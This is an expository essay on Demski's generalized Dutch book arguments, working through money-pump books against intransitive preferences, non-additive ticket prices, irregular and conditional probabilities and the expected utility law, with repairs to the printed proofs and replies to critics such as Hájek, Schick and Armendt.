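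The published proof needs two small repairs. Demski uses sums of finitely many powers of ε, which do not form a field because no such sum equals 1/(1 + ε). Allowing infinite series such as 1 − ε + ε² − ε³ + … fixes this, and the three steps work as before.

The second repair is to require every offer to contain only finitely many prospects. If an offer contained $1, $2, $3 and so on without end, no prospect would have the largest remainder, so the construction would choose nothing. If another agent chose $50 from this offer, the bookie could start it with $51, make the same offer and leave it a dollar worse off. The same would work for any other choice, so with infinite offers every agent would be open to a generalized Dutch book.

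### An agent that ignores its tickets

None of the three steps in the construction depends on contracts. The agent is therefore indifferent between having a ticket and not having it, and values every ticket at $0. The agent meets the condition that it must value contracts independently, but only because it ignores them.

It also makes the agent easy to exploit. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays $1 if "it will rain tomorrow or it will not" is true. The bookie offers a cent for the ticket, and the agent accepts. The bookie then tests the proposition, which can only come out true, and the agent has $0.01 instead of $1. This happens even if the agent's preferences over propositions are orderly.

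Lemma 1 therefore shows that agents with any preferences over propositions can satisfy the conditions on money. It doesn't show that satisfying them protects an agent from the bookie. Demski proves in a separate theorem that agents with suitable preferences can avoid every generalized Dutch book, using a different extension that does give tickets a value.

### A book against inconsistent menus

Demski's first two theorems need only a few of the conditions. Theorem 1 is about agents whose choices from a long menu conflict with their choices between two options. It states that if an agent avoids every generalized Dutch book, it must choose from any menu exactly the prospects it finds at least as good as each of the others in a direct comparison.

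Suppose an applicant prefers a post in Paris to one in Rome when only those two are on offer, but chooses Rome when Oslo is also on offer. The bookie gives the applicant the Paris post, then offers a choice of all three. The applicant chooses Rome. The bookie then offers to replace Rome with Paris for $5. With only these two options, the applicant prefers Paris and pays, ending up with the original post and $5 less.

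The theorem also has to cover an agent that leaves out a prospect it should have included. Demski starts the agent with the neglected prospect, lets it choose something else from the menu, and then charges it to switch back. This works if the agent strictly prefers the neglected prospect in a direct comparison, but he overlooks ties in his proof. For example, an applicant might be indifferent between Paris and Rome in a direct comparison, yet choose only Rome when Oslo is also available. After moving to Rome, this applicant would pay nothing to return to Paris.

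The bookie can still win by charging earlier. The condition about small fees guarantees that the applicant would still choose Rome from the longer menu at some small price, say $1. The bookie starts the applicant with Paris and offers a choice between Paris for free, Rome for $1 and Oslo for free. The applicant pays $1 for Rome. Since it is indifferent between Paris and Rome at equal prices, it would now rather have Paris with a balance of −$0.50 than Rome with a balance of −$1. The bookie offers this exchange, and the applicant ends up with Paris again and $0.50 less than it started with.

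A longer menu sometimes seems to give an agent a good reason to choose differently. Gustafsson discusses a traveller who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and prefers Rome to mountaineering, but would feel like a coward for staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. Such a traveller would stay at home if Rome were the only alternative, but might choose Rome if mountaineering were also available. Gustafsson would treat staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one as different outcomes, which the traveller may rank differently. In Demski's game, this distinction would make the cowardice part of the proposition the traveller holds, so staying at home would no longer be the same option on both menus.

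### A book against intransitive preferences

Theorem 2 states that an agent that avoids every generalized Dutch book must have transitive preferences. The proof uses the dean's scheme for an academic with only one strict preference. The academic makes two free exchanges, then pays a small fee to return to the original option.

Gustafsson gives an example of such preferences. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. The drinker starts with a three-lump cup. The bookie swaps it for a cup with two lumps, then swaps that for a cup with one, and finally charges $0.10 for a cup with three.

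The agent is indifferent to the free exchanges, so this version relies on the rule that the bookie decides ties. Armstrong's *Money pumping* solves this by having the bookie add a trinket to each tied trade and recover its value later. If the bookie pays the coffee drinker a cent for each of the first two exchanges, the drinker strictly prefers to make them, and the bookie still makes $0.08 after collecting the final fee.

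Trinkets don't work on everyone. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remains indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1, even though they would prefer a free trip to Boston to one that costs $1. Demski's condition on ties rules out this attitude. But the attitude is intransitive, so the condition seems to assume part of what Theorem 2 is supposed to prove. Gustafsson makes the same criticism of a similar principle in his own argument, and offers a second argument that doesn't use that principle.

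This criticism doesn't apply to Demski's proof, because the proof doesn't use the condition on ties. The bookie can start the traveller with the free trip to Boston, exchange it for Austin, and then exchange Austin for Boston at a cost of $1. Both exchanges are ties, so the bookie can choose them, and they leave the traveller a dollar worse off. If Theorem 2 is proved first, the condition on ties follows for any pair of prospects from transitivity and the preference for more money, so the repair to Theorem 1 can use it without an extra assumption. But in this order, the bookie's power over ties is more than a convenience.

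Neither theorem requires a test. In each book, the agent ends with its starting prospect minus a sum of money. It strictly regrets this outcome because it prefers more money to less. If it began with some tickets, it ends with the same ones, so its opinion of them doesn't affect the comparison.

### Are the conditions contrived?

Demski was uneasy about several parts of the construction and considered the long list of conditions on money the most glaring of them. While writing the proofs, he had changed some of his assumptions to make the arguments work.

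Demski's main defence is that the money and contracts are imaginary, so the conditions can't be false in the way a claim about real money can. He judges such thought experiments by whether the arguments based on them are convincing.

This answers the objection that people value money differently when rich than when poor. It is less effective against an agent that sees no reason to care about losing imaginary money. Demski conceded that the thought experiments may convince an agent only to the extent that they resemble situations it believes it could face. For example, if the bookie asks the hotel guest to imagine a payment smaller than any fraction of a cent, the guest can reply that no hotel accepts such payments.

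Demski also suggested that money might make transitivity "contagious". If an agent cares about even one real thing more or less independently of everything else, and that thing has the properties of money, a bookie can use it to argue for orderly preferences about everything else. Clean windows might play this role for the hotel guest, though dollars cannot.

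## How a test turns a wrong price into a loss

Demski defines an agent's probability for a proposition *A* as its price for the ticket [*A*, $1], meaning the amount of money the agent considers exactly as good as the ticket. This definition only renames the price, and an agent's prices may look nothing like probabilities.

His Theorem 4 states that an agent can avoid every generalized Dutch book only if its prices obey the three laws of probability: no price is negative, a certainty has a price of $1 (normalization), and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B when the two are incompatible (additivity). The theorem also requires a fourth law, regularity, under which no proposition that could be true has a price of zero.

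The book against a negative price already covers the first law. The other three need different books, and additivity needs an extra assumption that many philosophers reject.

### A ticket on a certainty

Suppose the agent values a $1 ticket on "it will rain tomorrow or it will not" at $0.90. The bookie starts the agent with this ticket and offers $0.95 for it. The agent prefers the money, so it sells. The bookie then tests the proposition, which can only come out true.

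If the agent's price is too high, say $1.10, the bookie starts it with $1.05 in cash and offers the ticket in exchange.

| Agent's price | Starts with | Trades it for | Has after the test | Would have had | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | Ticket | $0.95 | $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.05 |
| $1.10 | $1.05 | Ticket | $1.00 | $1.05 | −$0.05 |

Each strategy has only one play-out. The agent learns nothing new from the test but, as with the negative price, has no regret until the test settles the ticket.

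Brad Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993) describes the same mistake without a bookie. A bet that pays $1 if a tautology is true amounts to a gift of $1, so anyone who prices the bet at any other amount has given the same thing two different values.

### Two tickets in place of one

Someone is about to draw a ball from a bag of balls of several colours. The agent values a $1 ticket on red at $0.30 and one on blue at $0.30, but a $1 ticket on "red or blue" at only $0.50.

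The bookie starts the agent with the "red or blue" ticket and offers to exchange it for the two separate tickets for a $0.09 fee. To the agent, the separate tickets seem to be worth $0.60, $0.10 more than its current ticket, so the agent pays. The bookie then tests "red" and "blue".

| Ball | Two tickets pay | Fee | Agent has | Would have had | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $1.00 | $0.09 | $0.91 | $1.00 | −$0.09 |
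| Blue | $1.00 | $0.09 | $0.91 | $1.00 | −$0.09 |
| Another colour | $0.00 | $0.09 | −$0.09 | $0.00 | −$0.09 |

The two tickets always pay what the single ticket would have paid, so the agent gets nothing for its fee. If it had valued "red or blue" at $0.70, the bookie would have started it with the separate tickets and charged $0.09 to swap them for the single one, and the agent would have had the same three losses. At $0.60, the agent would have valued the single ticket and the pair equally, so it would not have paid to swap one for the other.

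### Who set the price of the pair?

The agent named prices for three tickets, each considered alone, but never named one for the red and blue tickets together. In the argument, that price comes from adding $0.30 and $0.30.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states this step as a separate premise: if an agent ought to pay *X* for one bet and *Y* for another, it ought to pay *X* + *Y* for both. Philosophers call this the package principle. Frederic Schick objected to it in 1986, and his objection applies to the agent with the bag. The agent can value each ticket at $0.30 alone and the two together at $0.50. It then sees no advantage in the exchange and refuses to pay the $0.09, so the bookie gets nothing even though the agent's prices still break the additivity law.

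Demski's argument for adding the prices needs no test. Suppose the agent values the pair at $0.50 and starts with both tickets. The bookie buys them together for $0.52, then sells them back one at a time for $0.29 each. The agent has both tickets again and is $0.06 poorer.

But if the pair is worth $0.50 to the agent and the red ticket alone is worth $0.30, the blue ticket adds only $0.20 once the agent has the red one, so the agent wouldn't pay $0.29 for it. The agent would pay at most $0.50 to get both tickets back, and would keep at least two cents of the bookie's money. The scheme works only if the agent values each ticket independently of the others it holds.

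Demski assumes the package principle in the last of his eight conditions on money and contracts. An agent that meets this condition already values the pair at $0.60, whether or not a bookie offers it trades. The principle is therefore a premise of Theorem 4, and the trades add no support for it.

### A cautious agent that no bookie can exploit

Prices that break the package principle need not be foolish. For example, an agent with no savings might get √*x* units of utility from having *x* dollars. This agent is risk-averse, since its first $100 adds 10 units of utility and its second $100 only about 4. It ranks its options by expected utility and believes a particular coin is fair.

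A ticket that pays $100 on heads gives this agent an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5. Since √25 is also 5, it values the ticket at $25. It values a $100 ticket on tails at $25 too. Together the tickets guarantee $100, so it values the pair at $100. Per dollar of payout, its prices are 0.25 for heads, 0.25 for tails and 1 for "heads or tails", which violates additivity.

A bookie couldn't buy the two tickets for little more than $25 each. While the agent has the tails ticket, the heads ticket protects it from ending up with nothing if the coin lands heads, so it won't sell the heads ticket for less than $56.25. At that price, it would have $56.25 after heads and $156.25 after tails, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 12.5 = 10, the same as a certain $100. It would then sell the tails ticket for $43.75, so the bookie would pay $100 in total.

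No other series of trades would guarantee a loss either. The agent accepts a trade only if the expected utility of everything it holds does not fall, and a loss in every outcome would lower that expected utility.

Some definitions nevertheless allow a Dutch book against someone who is cautious. In *Dutch books*, Diecidue and Wakker (2002) define a book as a set of preferences in which the preferred options together pay less than the rejected ones in every case. This counts as a certain loss even if no one trades. Suppose someone prefers $9 to a gamble that pays $20 if a coin lands heads, and also prefers $9 to one that pays $20 if it lands tails. The preferred options add up to $18 and the rejected ones to $20 however the coin lands, so there is a book against this person, though Diecidue and Wakker call such preferences natural.

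The same definition applies to a roulette player who likes a $1 bet on any single number. The wheel has 37 numbers and a winning bet returns $36, so betting on all of them would lose $1 whatever happened. The player may well want one bet without wanting all 37, because the first bet creates a chance of winning and later bets only increase it. Diecidue and Wakker do regard these preferences as irrational. A book in their sense can therefore come from either a bad habit or sensible caution, and we can't tell which from the book alone.

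Diecidue and Wakker also prove that their ban on books is equivalent to two conditions, provided that someone can rank all gambles consistently and name a fair price for each. The person must prefer a gamble that pays more in every case, and adding the same third gamble to two others must never reverse the person's preference between them. The first condition is hard to dispute. The second is a form of the package principle, and they consider it the essence of the argument.

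Suppose the ban covers only combinations of gambles in which no change of outcome raises one gamble's payoff and lowers another's. Prices must then be 0 for an impossible proposition and 1 for a certain one, and a proposition must never cost more than another that it entails. But prices need not be additive. Changing the outcome from heads to tails lowers the payoff of a ticket on heads and raises that of a ticket on tails, so the restricted ban does not cover the pair and allows a price of 0.40 for each. Diecidue and Wakker offer the theory mainly as a description of how people behave.

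### Replies to the critics

Prices can also fail in the other direction, when someone values separate tickets more than the package. In Armendt's example, a person has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would rather take a $6 cab. They would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, and would take the same bet on a five, but they refuse to take both because losing $2 would mean walking home.

One reply is that these examples measure value in the wrong units. A dollar matters much more to the traveller when it is the bus fare than when it is spare change. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Coherence*, distinguishes two ways of combining bets. The physical combination pays out the goods from both bets, while the mathematical combination pays the sum of their utilities. He points out that a quart of water and a quart of alcohol make less than two quarts of liquid, but this does not refute arithmetic.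 The Dutch book argument needs only the mathematical combination.

When the tickets pay in utility, the cautious agent's prices do add up. A heads ticket and a tails ticket that each pay 10 units are worth 5 each to the agent, and the two together are worth 10.

Demski's imaginary money is meant to behave like such units. One of his conditions is that adding the same sum to every option never changes a choice, and dollars fail this condition for the cautious agent. With no savings, it prefers $26 to the $100 heads ticket. With $1,000 already in hand, it values the ticket at about $49, so it prefers the ticket to $26. Theorem 4 therefore does not apply to this agent until the bookie finds a currency in which each extra unit is worth the same to the agent.

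This reply leaves little need for a Dutch book. As Hájek points out, theorists usually define utility through a proof like Savage's, which also gives the agent probabilities. Anyone who accepts such a proof already has an argument for the laws of probability. Skyrms accepts this connection between utility and probability, and concludes that a serious critic of the Dutch book argument must also criticize utility theory.

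Armendt has another reply, which tries to avoid a full theory of utility. If the traveller refuses a second bet because two losses together are more than twice as bad as one, the traveller should also refuse to double the first bet and risk $2 to win $12 on a six. But the argument already assumed that an agent's price per dollar of payout does not depend on the size of the bet, because the strength of a belief should not depend on how much is at stake. A critic who rejects the package principle for the traveller's reason is therefore rejecting this earlier assumption about belief and has not found a new gap in the argument.

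Armendt's reply deals with the traveller but not with the cautious agent. That agent always values a heads ticket at a quarter of its payout, so it would pay $25 for a $100 ticket and $100 for a $400 ticket. It meets the condition about stakes, yet its prices do not add up. Armendt acknowledges that his point about stakes does not explain why a package should never be worth more than the sum of its parts. He says convincing examples are harder to find, although he mentions a customer who will overpay for a single insurance policy with broad coverage. Unless such cases are widespread, he thinks, the argument remains a useful illustration of how belief guides choice. But ordinary risk aversion produces such cases whenever one bet protects against the loss of another, so the defence has to rely on payment in utility.

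Even paying bets in utility does not remove every interaction between them. Hájek imagines a man who is confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so if he buys a ticket on Labour, a ticket on her mood becomes less likely to pay. The tickets in Demski's game are imaginary, so holding one does not affect whether another pays. Outside the game, a defender of the argument cannot ignore such cases, because an agent's only faulty prices might be for tickets that interact like this.

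The package principle is least convincing for infinite packages. Hájek describes an example by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve will be expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many of them. For each piece, she does better to eat it than to leave it, whatever she does about the others, but eating them all gets her expelled. Demski's agent can hold only finitely many different tickets at once, so his theorem covers additivity for any finite number of propositions, but not for infinite collections.

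### A price of zero

The bookie enforces regularity as in the example of the coin that might land on its edge. An agent that prices *A* at zero gives away the ticket [*A*, $1], and the bookie tests *A*.

| Result of the test | Agent has | Would have had | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* is true | $0 | $1 | −$1 |
| *A* is false | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Shimony's semi-Dutch book supports regularity, which the traditional Dutch book argument does not do because it requires a guaranteed loss. An agent is strictly coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and is certain of one proposition given another only when the second entails the first. John Kemeny also considered this stricter standard, and his converse theorem appeared in the same year as Shimony's paper.

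Hájek doubts that violating strict coherence is inconsistent. The agent can admit that a loss is logically possible while being completely confident that it will not happen. An omniscient God would price every false proposition at zero, and so would be open to this book, but would be no worse off for it.

Strict coherence also conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for learning. Someone who learns *E* by this rule becomes certain of *E*, even if *E* is not a tautology, and so stops being strictly coherent. Demski's game avoids the conflict because once a test has shown that it is raining, no later test can show otherwise, so the agent loses nothing by valuing a no-rain ticket at zero. The regularity law applies to the agent's prices when the agent takes no particular fact as true.

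Regularity also requires numbers beyond the real numbers. Suppose a pointer can stop at any point on a dial, and the agent has a $1 ticket for each point. By additivity, at most ten tickets can have a price of $0.10 or more, at most a hundred can have a price of $0.01 or more, and so on. Going through these groups in turn would therefore list every ticket with a positive real price. But Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every point on a dial, so if prices are real numbers, some tickets must have a price of zero.

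With infinitesimals, the agent can instead price each ticket at ε dollars, so it refuses to give one away. It would sell a ticket for 2ε dollars, but the bookie could not exploit this, because the agent would be 2ε dollars ahead whenever the pointer stopped somewhere else. This is why Demski's theorem allows agents' probabilities to include infinitesimals.

### A test that leaves a ticket unsettled

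In the books against wrong prices, the bookie's tests settle every ticket involved. A bookie can also run a test that changes a ticket's value without settling it. Demski does not discuss such tests, and the following book is an original calculation under his rules.

Suppose the agent values a $1 ticket on heavy rain at $0.30 and a $1 ticket on rain of any kind at $0.60. Demski's conditions allow the price of a ticket to depend on the proposition the agent holds, and the four laws do not specify how. Suppose the agent would value the heavy-rain ticket at $0.70 once it holds "it rains".

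The bookie starts the agent with the heavy-rain ticket and offers to exchange it, for a fee of $0.05, for a ticket that pays $0.60 if it rains. Ten tickets that each pay $0.10 if it rains are equivalent to one that pays $1, so by the package principle each is worth $0.06 to the agent. The new ticket is equivalent to six of them, so it is worth $0.36. This is $0.06 more than the price of the heavy-rain ticket, so the agent pays the fee. The bookie then tests whether it rains, and stops.

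| Result of the test | Agent has | Would have had | Difference, at the agent's own prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $0.55 | Heavy-rain ticket, worth $0.70 | −$0.15 |
| No rain | −$0.05 | $0.00 | −$0.05 |

The agent has strict regret in both cases. The bookie must not also test for heavy rain, because if the rain turned out to be light, the agent would have $0.55 instead of a losing ticket and would be glad it had traded. The loss after rain therefore depends on how much the agent values a ticket that might still win or lose, while the loss after no rain is a loss of cash.

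A bookie could also guarantee a loss for an agent that ignored the rain and kept its price at $0.30. The bookie would start the agent with a ticket that pays $0.40 if it rains, worth 0.40 × $0.60 = $0.24, and charge $0.05 to exchange it for the heavy-rain ticket. If it rained, the agent would have a ticket it valued at $0.30 and a debt of $0.05, instead of $0.40. If it did not rain, the agent would have lost $0.05.

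In general, let *a* be the price of the heavy-rain ticket, *e* the price of the rain ticket, and *v* the price of the heavy-rain ticket once the agent holds "it rains". If *v* is greater than *a*/*e*, the bookie chooses an amount *x* between them. A ticket that pays *x* if it rains is worth *xe*, which is more than *a*, so the agent will pay a small fee to exchange the heavy-rain ticket for it. After rain, the agent has less than *x* in place of a ticket now worth *v*. If *v* is less than *a*/*e*, the bookie offers the reverse exchange. The agent avoids this loss only if *v* = *a*/*e*, which here is 0.30/0.60 = 0.50. This ratio is the usual definition of the conditional probability of heavy rain given rain. Regularity ensures that *e* is never zero, so the ratio exists.

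De Finetti had derived the same ratio in 1937 from a bet on heavy rain that both sides cancel if there is no rain. At a price of $0.50, the agent gains $0.50 if the rain is heavy, loses $0.50 if it is light, and neither gains nor loses if it stays dry. The agent gets the same results by trading a ticket that pays $0.50 on rain for the $1 heavy-rain ticket. De Finetti's argument requires the agent's price for the cancellable bet to match its prices for ordinary tickets, and any book the argument produces pays out in cash. The partial test needs no cancellable bet, but it relies on how the agent ranks a ticket that is still open.

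Both arguments concern the coherence of the agent's prices at one time, which Skyrms calls static coherence. The agent's price of $0.70 is part of how it already ranks prospects that include rain. The partial test does not show whether the agent will have the right price tomorrow if it rains. David Lewis's argument for conditionalization addresses that question, and it requires offers after the test.

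The partial test also assumes that testing a proposition does not affect other propositions. Hájek discusses an example adapted from Colin Howson in which this assumption fails. Someone may think it unlikely that they will ever know the CIA is spying on them, even if it is, because spies are good at hiding. But if a test revealed the spying, they would know about it, so a high price for the "I know" ticket after the test would be reasonable, even though the ratio of the earlier prices was low. The book would count against this person only because the test had helped to make it true that they know.

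### Propositions that no test can settle

In Demski's setup the bookie can test any proposition, but some propositions can't be tested in practice. For example, nobody can now find out whether the number of sparrows in London at noon on 1 January 1800 was even, because nobody counted them at the time.

Suppose an agent values a $1 ticket on "even" at $0.40 and a $1 ticket on "odd" at $0.40. If a test were possible, the bookie could start the agent with both tickets, buy them for $0.85 and then reveal the answer, leaving the agent with $0.85 instead of $1. Without a test, the agent has $0.85 instead of two tickets it values at $0.80 in total, so it has no reason to regret the sale.

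Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that the outcomes of the bets in a Dutch book argument must be verified, and that the argument should therefore use intuitionistic logic. In this logic, one may assert "*A* or not *A*" only after establishing *A* or establishing not *A*. An agent can then value "even or not even" at $0.80, the sum of its two prices, without breaking the laws of probability for this logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weatherson stated these laws and gave a Dutch book argument for them.

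If the bookie keeps the ordinary rules of logic, additivity fails instead. A ticket on "even or odd" then pays $1 even if nobody counts the sparrows, so its price must be $1, but the separate tickets can remain at $0.40 each. Suppose the bookie starts the agent with the separate tickets and charges $0.19 to exchange them for the combined one. The agent ends up with $0.81 in place of two open tickets that it values at $0.80, so it has no regret. Hájek observes that the Dutch book argument doesn't determine which logic to use, even though the choice affects which losses count as certain.

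Some losses are in one sense certain, although nobody could have predicted them by reasoning alone. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H₂O. If they are right, a bet against "water is H₂O" was bound to lose even before chemists discovered the formula, when it was still reasonable to doubt the proposition. Demski's game starts from a collection of propositions in which the contradictions are already marked, so whether an agent who would make this bet is open to a Dutch book depends on whether "water is not H₂O" is marked as a contradiction.

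Unproved logical truths are a harder case, because they count as certain under any version of the normalization law that covers all of logic. Suppose an agent values a ticket on an unproved statement at $0.50 and knows only that the statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. A book that guarantees a loss exists in either case. The bookie buys the ticket from the agent for $0.55 if the statement is a truth, and sells it to the agent for $0.45 if it is a falsehood. But the bookie knows no more than the agent, so it cannot tell which book to use. It also cannot always find out, because no general procedure can decide whether a sentence is a logical truth.

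The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an agent forced to bet on such a statement may do better to announce an extreme price, even if its evidence supports being only half confident. At a price of $0.50, it is certain to lose to a bookie who happens to take the right side, while at $0 or $1 it has some chance of being exactly right and losing nothing.

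## Averaging and expected utility: offers that change the proposition held

The four laws in Theorem 4 govern the prices of tickets. They don't constrain how much an agent wants a proposition to be true, so an agent whose prices obey them could still value "I have a post in Paris or Rome" above a post in either city. Theorems 3 and 5 in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* cover these values. Theorem 6 proves the converse, that an agent whose values and probabilities satisfy the required laws can avoid every generalized Dutch book.

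The proof of Theorem 3 works apart from a misprint, where the bookie offers "*A* and *B*", a contradiction, instead of "*A* or *B*", but the printed proofs of Theorems 5 and 6 contain real errors.

### Two books for averaging

Theorem 3 states that an agent must obey averaging to avoid every generalized Dutch book. Averaging means that if *A* and *B* are incompatible, the agent ranks "*A* or *B*" no higher than the better of the two and no lower than the worse.

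Suppose a traveller values a holiday in Athens at $2 and a holiday in Bergen at $3, and can't have both. The traveller values "Athens or Bergen" at $4. The bookie starts the traveller with Bergen and offers to swap it for "Athens or Bergen" for a fee of $0.50. After the fee, the swap seems to leave the traveller with something worth $3.50, which is more than $3, so the traveller accepts. The bookie then tests "Athens".

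| Result of the test | Traveller has | Would have had | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | $1.50 | $3.00 | −$1.50 |
| Bergen | $2.50 | $3.00 | −$0.50 |

The opposite mistake allows a book like the one against the applicant who valued "Paris or Rome" below either city. Suppose the traveller values "Athens or Bergen" at only $1. The bookie gives the traveller "Athens or Bergen" to start with, then charges $0.50 to exchange it for Athens. After a test of "Athens", the traveller is left with $1.50. Declining the exchange would have led, without paying, to either Athens, worth $2, or Bergen, worth $3.

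With a fee this small, the bookie has to choose the right city each time. In the first book, the bookie starts the traveller with Bergen, the better city. A traveller who started with Athens would finish with $2.50 instead of $2 whenever the test showed Bergen. In the second book, the bookie sells Athens, the worse city. A traveller who paid $0.50 for Bergen would have $2.50, more than they would have by getting Athens for free.

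A traveller who likes surprises might enjoy not knowing the destination. The proposition should include that suspense, because "Athens or Bergen" is true whether or not the traveller knows which. "Athens after a week of suspense" may well be worth more to them than plain Athens.

### The expected utility law

Averaging only sets limits. A job applicant who values Paris at $10 and Rome at $4 could obey it by valuing "Paris or Rome" at $5 or at $9. Theorem 5 fixes the exact figure. For incompatible *A* and *B*,

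*V*(*A* or *B*) × Pr(*A* or *B*) = *V*(*A*) × Pr(*A*) + *V*(*B*) × Pr(*B*),

where *V* is the value of a proposition in money and Pr is the price of a $1 ticket. With the applicant's probabilities of 0.3 for Paris and 0.1 for Rome, this gives the same $8.50 as Jeffrey's calculation, but Demski wants to derive it from the threat of a loss.

He measures values from the tautology ⊤, so holding no particular fact is worth $0. The values of any proposition and its opposite, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore sum to $0. Suppose a litigant thinks she is as likely to win as to lose. "I win or I lose" is a tautology, so her values for winning and losing must cancel out, as $5 and −$5 do. If she instead values winning at $6 and losing at −$4, the expected utility law makes ⊤ worth 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $4 = $1, but she values it at $0. She still satisfies averaging, because $0 lies between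 −$4 and $6.

### The trade in the printed proof

Demski's bookie first gives this litigant two tickets, [win, −$6] and [lose, $4]. (His proof uses very slightly different sums.) At her prices the tickets are worth −$3 and $2, or −$1 together, so she will pay just under $1 to get rid of them. The bookie then tests whether she wins. Rounding the fee to $1, the results are as follows.

| Ruling | Litigant has | Would have had | Difference |
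|---|---|---|---|
| Win | $6 − $1 = $5 | $6 − $6 = $0 | +$5 |
| Lose | −$4 − $1 = −$5 | −$4 + $4 = $0 | −$5 |

She is about $5 better off if she wins, so this is not a generalized Dutch book. She has paid a fair price to get out of a bet, and a litigant with consistent values and the same ticket prices would do the same.

The mistake seems to be in the value assigned to what she holds if she accepts the trade. Each ticket cancels the value of one ruling, so declining leaves her with about $0 either way. The proof works only if accepting leaves her with about −$1 either way, which is the value of "I win or I lose" minus the fee. But once the test has settled the ruling, she holds either "I win" or "I lose", worth $6 or −$4, rather than "I win or I lose".

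The second half of the printed proof covers values that are too low and reverses the trade. If she valued winning at $4 and losing at −$6, she would pay almost $1 for the tickets [win, −$4] and [lose, $6]. She would then be about $5 better off if she lost the case.

### Why tickets alone cannot expose her

The printed argument fails whatever tickets are chosen. In its trade, the litigant holds ⊤ both before and after the offer, so her regret depends on comparing two holdings that contain the same ruling. If she wins, the $6 is in both holdings and cancels out. Only the money and the tickets remain, and nothing is wrong with her ticket prices.

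To see this more generally, compare her with a second litigant who has the same ticket prices but values winning at $5 and losing at −$5. The two always make the same choices among offers that leave ⊤ in place, and afterwards they always agree about which results are worse. The second litigant has consistent values, so by Theorem 6 (once repaired) no bookie can exploit her, and so no bookie can exploit the first litigant with these offers either. Passing through other propositions on the way back to ⊤ would not help the bookie, because with transitive preferences only the first and last holdings matter.

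The bookie must therefore leave her with a different proposition from the one she started with. A plain sale is not enough. If she starts with nothing and buys "I win" for $5.50, she finishes with something worth $0.50. The purchase is excusable under Demski's definition because declining might have left her with a lost case, worth −$4, so the bookie must first remove that excuse.

### A repair using a hedge

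The following repair is original, not from Demski's post. The bookie starts the litigant with (⊤, $0, {[win, −$5], [lose, $5]}). At her prices the tickets are worth −$2.50 and $2.50, so she values the whole holding at $0. But she will have $1 whether she wins ($6 − $5) or loses (−$4 + $5).

The bookie offers to exchange this for (win, −$5.50, ∅). She values that at $0.50, so she accepts, and the bookie tests whether she wins.

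| Holding | Her value before the test | Worth if she wins | Worth if she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular fact, with both tickets | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| "I win", with a balance of −$5.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 | Impossible |

She ends with $0.50, and every possible result of declining was worth $1. This is strict regret on either reading of Demski's definition.

If her values are $4 and −$6, the bookie reverses the exchange. It starts her with (win, −$4.50, ∅), which she values at −$0.50. It then offers the holding with no particular fact and the same two tickets, which she values at $0, so she accepts. The test shows either a win, worth $4 − $5 = −$1, or a loss, worth −$6 + $5 = −$1. If she had declined, the test could only have shown a win, and she would have had −$0.50.

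### A cautious applicant

The same method works when *A* and *B* don't cover every possibility. Suppose the job applicant holds "Paris or Rome" and gives extra weight to disappointment. It sets its value *x* so that the gain from Paris, weighted by its probability, equals twice the shortfall from Rome, weighted the same way: 0.3 × (10 − *x*) = 2 × 0.1 × (*x* − 4). This gives *x* = $7.60, which is between $4 and $10 but less than the $8.50 that the law requires.

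Given "Paris or Rome", the probability of Paris is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the probability of Rome is 0.25. The bookie adds the tickets [Paris, −$1.50] and [Rome, $4.50]. Their combined price is 0.75 × −$1.50 + 0.25 × $4.50 = $0, so the applicant still values its holding at $7.60, but the holding will be worth $8.50 in either city. The bookie then offers Paris in exchange for the holding and a $2 fee. This offer is worth $8 to the applicant, so it accepts and finishes $0.50 worse off than if it had declined.

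In general, let *a* and *b* be the probabilities of *A* and *B* given "*A* or *B*", and let *w* = *aV*(*A*) + *bV*(*B*). The bookie uses the tickets [*A*, *w* − *V*(*A*)] and [*B*, *w* − *V*(*B*)]. Together they cost *a*(*w* − *V*(*A*)) + *b*(*w* − *V*(*B*)) = *w* − *w* = 0, and they make "*A* or *B*" worth *w* whichever is true. If the agent values "*A* or *B*" at less than *w*, the bookie exchanges it for *A* plus or minus a sum that brings the total to a value between the agent's figure and *w*. If the agent values it at more than *w*, the exchange goes the other way. The calculation requires the agent to price tickets by conditional probability, which the earlier book with a partial test enforces.

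### What the repair assumes

The litigant's obvious defence is to notice that the two tickets and the uncertain ruling together guarantee her $1, value the whole holding at $1, and refuse to exchange it for something worth $0.50. She would keep the same values for winning and losing, and the bookie would get nothing.

Demski's rules don't allow this defence, because his last condition on money makes her value each ticket separately, which is the package principle again. The cautious applicant is cautious about cities but prices tickets at exactly their expected payoff, and the bookie profits from the difference. An applicant who was equally cautious about both would already have violated the package principle. Demski's conditions had therefore already imposed an attitude to risk on tickets, and Theorem 5 extends it to propositions. Someone who rejected the package principle in Theorem 4 has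 no new reason to accept expected utility here.

The hedge also needs payments of the right size. If amounts of money are real numbers, some sum always exactly matches the value of a proposition, because under Demski's conditions enough money can reverse any preference and a small enough fee never does. If infinitesimal amounts are allowed, there may be no such sum. In the construction that proves Lemma 1, the agent would give up any finite amount of money to have Paris instead of Rome, but no infinite amount. The difference in value falls in a gap between finite and infinite sums, so no payment comes close to it.

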